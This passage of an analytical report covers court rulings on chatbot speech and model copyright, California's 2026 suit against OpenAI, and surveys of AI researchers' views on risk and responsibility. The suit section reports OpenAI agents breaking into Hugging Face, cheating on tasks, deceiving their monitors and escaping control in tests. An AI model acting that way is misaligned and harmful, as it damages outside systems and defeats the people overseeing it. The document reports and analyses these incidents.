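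A company that describes its chatbot as a machine for stringing words together weakens its claim to free-speech protection and makes it easier for a court to treat the chatbot as a product that can be defective. If the company instead stresses that the chatbot communicates ideas, it strengthens its constitutional defence but has a harder time arguing that the chatbot merely calculates.

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway got this wrong, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Their side has a good argument that does not require the chatbot to have a mind. People make expressive choices when they design a chatbot, as they do when they design a game, and readers can have an interest in a text whoever or whatever produced it. Conway's acceptance of users' rights is compatible with that argument. Her order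 does not bind other judges, and no higher court will rule on the question in this case because the parties agreed in January 2026 to a settlement with confidential terms.

### Do a model's numbers contain a song?

Copyright law restricts copying, so courts had to ask what a trained model contains. Judges in London and Munich gave different answers within a week of each other in November 2025.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom. Getty continued to argue that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court ruled on 4 November that an intangible thing such as software can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains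 a copy. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains that Stable Diffusion did not meet this condition because it did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures, even though training had exposed its parameters to them.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine authors. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI answered that its models do not store particular texts and that their parameters reflect patterns learned from all the training data, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). On 11 November 2025, the court decided that the models had unlawfully reproduced the lyrics. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over many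 parameters, because the model could produce them in recognisable form.

A model's probabilities can hold a text. If a model gives each correct next word in a 30-word verse a probability of 0.99, it will produce the entire verse about 74 percent of the time (0.99 to the 30th power is about 0.74). For a verse it has not memorised, the probability might be 0.2 per word, and the model would produce the verse about once in a billion trillion attempts. "It only predicts the next word" is true in both cases, but in the first the model also works much like a stored copy of the verse. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* notes that courts had already applied the German rule to compressed files, which also do not resemble the original work.

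The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. The Munich court had long passages of recognisable lyrics, while the London judge found that Stable Diffusion held no copies. The judges may also have disagreed about how directly a work has to be present in a set of numbers, which higher courts can still resolve. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the judge said that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". No appeal ruling appears to have followed. According to Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*, the Munich decision was not final either, and OpenAI announced an appeal.

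The legal rules in the disputes about prison, credit and jobs concern decisions, so the important fact was how much people relied on the system. Copyright law concerns objects, and whether an object is a copy depends partly on what it contains. A technical account of how a model works can therefore win a copyright case, as it did in London, although the Munich judges gave more weight to the model's output. Free speech law falls between the two, because a court can consider how a chatbot produces its words or what they do for the reader. These few cases come from different legal systems and several are at an early stage, so they can't establish a general rule. But none of the courts held that a system was exempt from the law just because it was statistical.

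### California's suit over the July break-in

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities over the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit rests on the state's ban on unfair business practices and on the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Florida's attorney general made a similar claim in June, calling ChatGPT a public nuisance because of its effects on users, particularly minors, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

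The California complaint describes models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the people who monitor them. OpenAI has not publicly argued that a statistical model cannot do such things, as someone who accepts the agency claim might. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson told the Associated Press that OpenAI takes "misalignment" seriously and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

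The case does not require a court to decide whether the agents had goals. Smoke from a factory has no intentions but can still be a nuisance, and a court would ask what the factory's owner knew and did. Investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR doubted this. OpenAI's duties to the public would be the same in either case.

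What OpenAI could foresee is likely to matter more. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The force of this allegation depends partly on how many of the incidents came before July. If many did, OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody expects software to depart from its instructions. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports a further allegation that the company obstructed the inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

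California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted only about 50 undisclosed incidents, the penalties for both defendants would total $250,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counted every user the company had misled. Bonta is also seeking court orders, which may matter more because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. No court has yet ruled on any of these claims.

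## What AI researchers say in surveys, 2016 to 2026

Most AI systems never come before a judge. Their developers decide what the systems predict, what data they learn from and which tests they have to pass, so it matters how many developers accept the oversight claim. No survey of AI researchers appears to have asked about it directly, so the only evidence is indirect.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) came closest to asking about the oversight claim. It asked people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether better data and more accurate models could in principle solve the main ethical challenges of current machine learning. Agreeing with this is not the same as agreeing with the oversight claim, because a researcher could believe that better data would fix a biased hiring program and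 still want a law that makes employers obtain that data. The statement also includes no reason, so a researcher could agree with it without believing it is true because the systems are statistical.

### One worry each

The University College London survey, which produced the "statistical methods" and "just a software" answers, is probably the largest of its kind. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of 165,226 people who had recently posted AI-related papers to an online archive, and in June 2024 they emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of those invited, 5,318 people finished it, and the team analysed the answers of 4,260, or about 4 percent.

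The survey was in English and offered no payment. Seventy-seven percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results are weaker evidence about the companies that build the largest models. O’Donovan and colleagues also assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to answer.

The survey asked people what one thing most worried them about AI, and 3,718 wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories, placing each in up to three. The team uses the "statistical methods" answer as its example of concern about public understanding of AI, a category with 5.4 percent of the answers, or about 200 people. It uses "Just a software" as its example for the 1.4 percent, about 50 people, who said that nothing worried them.

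A quoted answer does not show how common a view is, and the size of its category is only slightly more informative. A researcher who thinks the public overrates chatbots and one who thinks the public underrates them could both be counted under "public understanding". The 50 unworried people may each have had a different reason, and some people outside that group might accept the oversight claim. Someone who thinks AI needs only technical evaluation could still worry most about its mistakes, as the 4.0 percent in the "performance" category did, because technical evaluation is meant to find mistakes.

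Other respondents worried about AI because they had a low opinion of its abilities. One wrote, "AI does not think and has no ethics or morals." Another did not fear a rogue superintelligent machine, but feared what armies, criminals and profit-hungry companies would do with AI that is much more "stupid." Weizenbaum made a similar argument in 1976.

O'Donovan and colleagues give most prominence to the finding that only 3.4 percent of the answers named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe. They see this as a corrective to a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices, and conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology whose uses can do harm.

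However, even the largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6 percent. The team counted alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 10.4 percent, almost as much as malicious use. Not all of these people had a catastrophe in mind, but the team's example of an alignment concern is high-stakes decisions by systems that may not share human interests. The low figure for existential risk therefore depends partly on how the team divided the categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

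### Why the headlines disagree

Another large survey seems to show the opposite. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers whom the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed in October 2023. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

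Both results can be true. A researcher could expect superintelligence in about 40 years and see a 10 percent chance that it will wipe out humanity, but be nearly certain that AI will spread false stories before the next election. This researcher would answer "misinformation" in London's survey and "10 percent" in the AI Impacts survey. If every AI researcher held these views, the first survey would find nobody who was most worried about extinction, even though everybody in the second would report a substantial chance of it.

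In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence to rebut Bostrom's book. The poll asked only when superintelligence would arrive, but Etzioni published the results under a headline saying that experts did not regard it as a threat to humanity. The same imaginary researcher would have looked unconcerned in this poll too. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5 percent answered more than 25 years, 25 percent said never, and 7.5 percent said 10 to 25 years.

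Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, had taken part in Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell complained in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had counted this answer as evidence that Russell saw no threat. Etzioni had reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon. They wrote that by that logic people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They added that the same data would support the headline that 75 percent of experts consider superintelligence inevitable. Etzioni replied that he had offered unique data and still disagreed with them on many details.

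Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll could show. A quarter of the fellows answered "never", which is compatible with the capability claim, but the poll had no question about their reasons.

When Michael and colleagues asked about danger, without asking for a probability, 36 percent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a less extreme statement. Others objected that AI doesn't make decisions at all, because people choose the training data, the design and where to use the system. They used something like the agency claim to place responsibility on people, much as critics did in the LaMDA dispute.

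| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Etzioni's poll, 2016 | When will superintelligence arrive? | 92.5% said in more than 25 years or never |
| Michael and colleagues, 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war? | 36% agreed |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | How likely is an outcome as bad as human extinction? | 38 to 51% gave at least a 10% chance |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | How far do people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research? | 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely |
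| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |

The two results from 2023 come from the same survey, and a journalist could use one to alarm readers and the other to reassure them. The results are compatible because a researcher can think that the public fears the wrong things, such as robots that hate people, and still see a serious risk.

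Small changes in wording also changed the answers. One version of the AI Impacts survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 47 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Another version asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. This narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the general one, yet 51 percent put its chance at 10 percent or more. Different people answered the two versions and the gap could be chance, but consistent estimates should have been lower for the narrower question.

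Forecasts of timing varied much more. Respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. They also describe a study by other researchers in which the public's estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked.

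Some researchers objected to the AI Impacts survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, partly because some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because its questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Critics also noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that campaign on existential risk. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should establish whether researchers consider existential risk a concern.

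Grace's reply is persuasive for that limited purpose. About 15 percent of the people invited took part, but only about a tenth of them said they had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners probably did not dominate the sample. The survey is good evidence that many researchers do not rule out a catastrophe, but it does not reliably show how likely one is. London's survey is better evidence of what researchers want others to focus on. It cannot show that the other 97 percent dismiss existential risk, because respondents were asked for only one worry.

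### Tools without goals

Nobody has counted how many researchers think AI has no goals because it is statistical. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts about the claim that AI has no goals, but not about this reason for it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field transcribed 42 of the interviews about AI risk that Vael Gates had conducted with around 100 AI experts in 2022, used an LLM to extract the main objections, and turned the leading ones into nine statements for a questionnaire. Of about 1,090 people who received it, 111 responded, most of them academics.

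The table shows the share who agreed with four of the statements, and the average answer in each group on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
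| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to believe that AIs could be switched off and that others overstate the risks. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, and researchers should worry about catastrophe. The clusters overlap, however. In the whole sample, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought that people overstate those risks, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements.

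Respondents who knew less about safety research were more likely to hold the tool view. The questionnaire included the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems more capable than the people checking them. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The questionnaire also included "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Bostrom's argument that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Only 21 percent of respondents knew this term well or fairly well, and 29 percent of them expected AIs to remain tools without goals, compared with 41 percent of the others.

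Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. About two dozen people knew each term, so the gap between 29 and 41 percent could easily be chance. The gap over the off switch is harder to explain by chance, but most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field also held. There were at most about ten of them, and they rejected the off switch almost unanimously, which could account for much of the difference. People also probably read about safety because they are already worried.

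Field's own experiment gives the explanation little support. Respondents read one of four short passages, three of them about dangers from advanced technology, then rated the statements again, and their views hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing the subject, but if people were sceptical simply because they had never encountered the arguments, even a short introduction might have changed some people's views.

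Respondents could doubt that AI has goals and still consider it dangerous. When Field asked what the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was, one person answered that current LLMs "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", rather than evil AI.

Grace's survey included a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI may do exactly what people ask and still not give them the result they hoped for, which recalls Lovelace's point about wrong orders. The argument bears on the second half of the agency claim, that AI cannot act against its users' wishes, but does not depend on AI having goals. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, although respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other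 problems. Of 11 traits that the most advanced systems might have by 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one that the typical respondent considered less likely than not.

### Understanding, thinking and feeling

Researchers are more evenly divided over the capability claim. Michael and colleagues asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in a non-trivial sense. Fifty-one percent agreed that it could, and 67 percent agreed when the model also had access to images or other data. Bender and Koller had argued two years earlier that a model trained only on text could not.

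The result came from 327 researchers, about 5 percent of those eligible. Americans were overrepresented, making up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's main association. Among the Americans, 61 percent thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31 percent of Europeans. If Americans had made up 35 percent of the sample and each group's answers had stayed the same, overall agreement would have been about 45 percent. The questionnaire did not define "understand", so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

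In 2025, Loakman and Lin asked 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public whether AI is "capable of thinking and being conscious" (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026). Both groups mostly rejected the idea, with an average of 2.22 out of 5 for practitioners and 1.44 for the public. Because the question combined thinking with consciousness, a low score could mean disbelief in either or both, and someone who thinks that AI can reason but feels nothing had no accurate answer to give.

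In Loakman and Lin's survey, many members of the public who did not believe AI has a mind still worried about it. Public respondents' average agreement that AI can think and be conscious was 1.44 on a scale that starts at 1. No more than 22 percent can therefore have answered 3 or higher, so at least 78 percent disagreed. Of all the public respondents, 83 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, so at least 60 percent must have held both views. Loakman and Lin recruited through mailing lists, social media and a survey exchange, mainly in Europe, so the percentages may not hold for the wider public. Among practitioners, 46 percent saw a negative effect, but their answers on thinking were too mixed for the same calculation.

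*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The survey asked only about experience, defined as perceiving and feeling the world from a single point of view. The median researcher gave a 1 percent chance that any AI system had such experience at the time, 25 percent that one would by 2034, and 70 percent by 2100. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that no AI system ever would, and the median member of the public gave 25 percent.

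Researchers were also less likely than the public to think that abilities require subjective experience. Most members of the public thought an AI would need it to match people as a therapist, a judge or the author of a complex book. Among researchers, there was no such majority for any ability on the list. Many researchers evidently separate what a system can do from whether it feels anything, as Aaronson does. Their confidence that today's AI feels nothing is therefore weak evidence of what they think it can do.

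Some researchers have narrower doubts, about current methods. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. This judgement concerns only one way of reaching a very high standard, and it does not imply that statistical systems cannot reason.

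All these surveys took place before 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and AI-generated proofs settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The 2022 answers about language models also predate ChatGPT. Researchers may since have changed their views considerably on what statistical systems can discover or whether they stay under control.

### Who should answer for the results

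London's survey had the most direct questions about responsibility. Two thirds of the respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Nearly all thought it important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups. Only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images, and more than 65 percent wanted some restriction, such as asking for permission or letting creators opt out. These answers are hard to reconcile with the oversight claim, since technical evaluation cannot establish whether a photographer should have a say in how a company uses a photograph.

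Nearly a quarter of the answers about worries mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, which all happen after a system leaves the laboratory. Fewer respondents worried about the technology itself or the people who build it. O'Donovan and colleagues interpret this as some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for the uses. They add that researchers do not treat AI as morally neutral, citing respondents' concerns about training data and industry's control of research.

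A researcher can accept this division without accepting the oversight claim. They may think that ethics and law matter a great deal but are somebody else's job. The practical result can still be the same. Suppose a university group publishes a language model, a software company builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys the tool. The group tests the model's accuracy and leaves its use to the company. The company tests the ranking and leaves the decision to the employer, who assumes that the company has dealt with discrimination. All three believe in ethical scrutiny, but none of them has carried it out.

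Interviews suggest that some AI developers pass responsibility to others. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many did not think that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were theirs to answer, or that they were in a position to answer them, and some expected the next or previous person in the chain to do so. In *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020), Will Orr and Jenny Davis describe a similar pattern among 21 practitioners in Australia, who accepted some responsibility but spread the rest among the organisations that set their tasks, the users and the systems. Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common this habit is, but they do show that a developer can pass responsibility along without arguing that statistics is harmless.

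The habit may also explain why two thirds of researchers agreed that creators are responsible, since a respondent at a university may have pictured the creators as large companies. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's full report on the survey, reports that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning after the main choices about a technology have been made. It also finds that they tend to blame public attitudes on a lack of knowledge. Karanam notes that the focus on use matches calls from technology optimists to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. Andreessen's firm and Ng made that argument against AI laws, and it could appeal even to researchers who don't believe that AI is only statistics.

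Few researchers seem to be indifferent to the risks and benefits of AI. In a study published in 2025 and summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped people by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. Only 0.2 percent of the scientists, about five people, were indifferent. The largest group, 40.9 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 percent were simply positive about AI, compared with 4.4 percent of the public. People who think AI needs little scrutiny are most likely to be in this positive group.

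Support for safety research is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of that research is technical and a person who accepts the oversight claim could still want more of it. Grace and colleagues found that the share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023. Questions about law are more revealing. A 2024 Pew Research Center survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues also cite, found that AI experts shared the public's desire for more regulation.

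The wording matters here too. Dreksler and colleagues found that 78 percent of AI researchers rejected the statement that governments should never regulate AI systems with subjective experience, but only 41 percent agreed that governments should regulate them now, and 40 percent disagreed. More researchers, 68 percent, agreed that developers should put safeguards in place now, though the statement did not specify what the safeguards should protect against.

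The clearest evidence that researchers apply ethical scrutiny to their own field comes from an older survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021). It covered 524 researchers in the autumn of 2019, before NeurIPS began to require statements on broader impact. Of these, 59 percent supported reviewing work for possible harm before publication if it had some chance of an adverse impact. Their views also depended on the purpose of the work. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers' working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics, which can use much the same statistical methods. Thirty-one percent said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.
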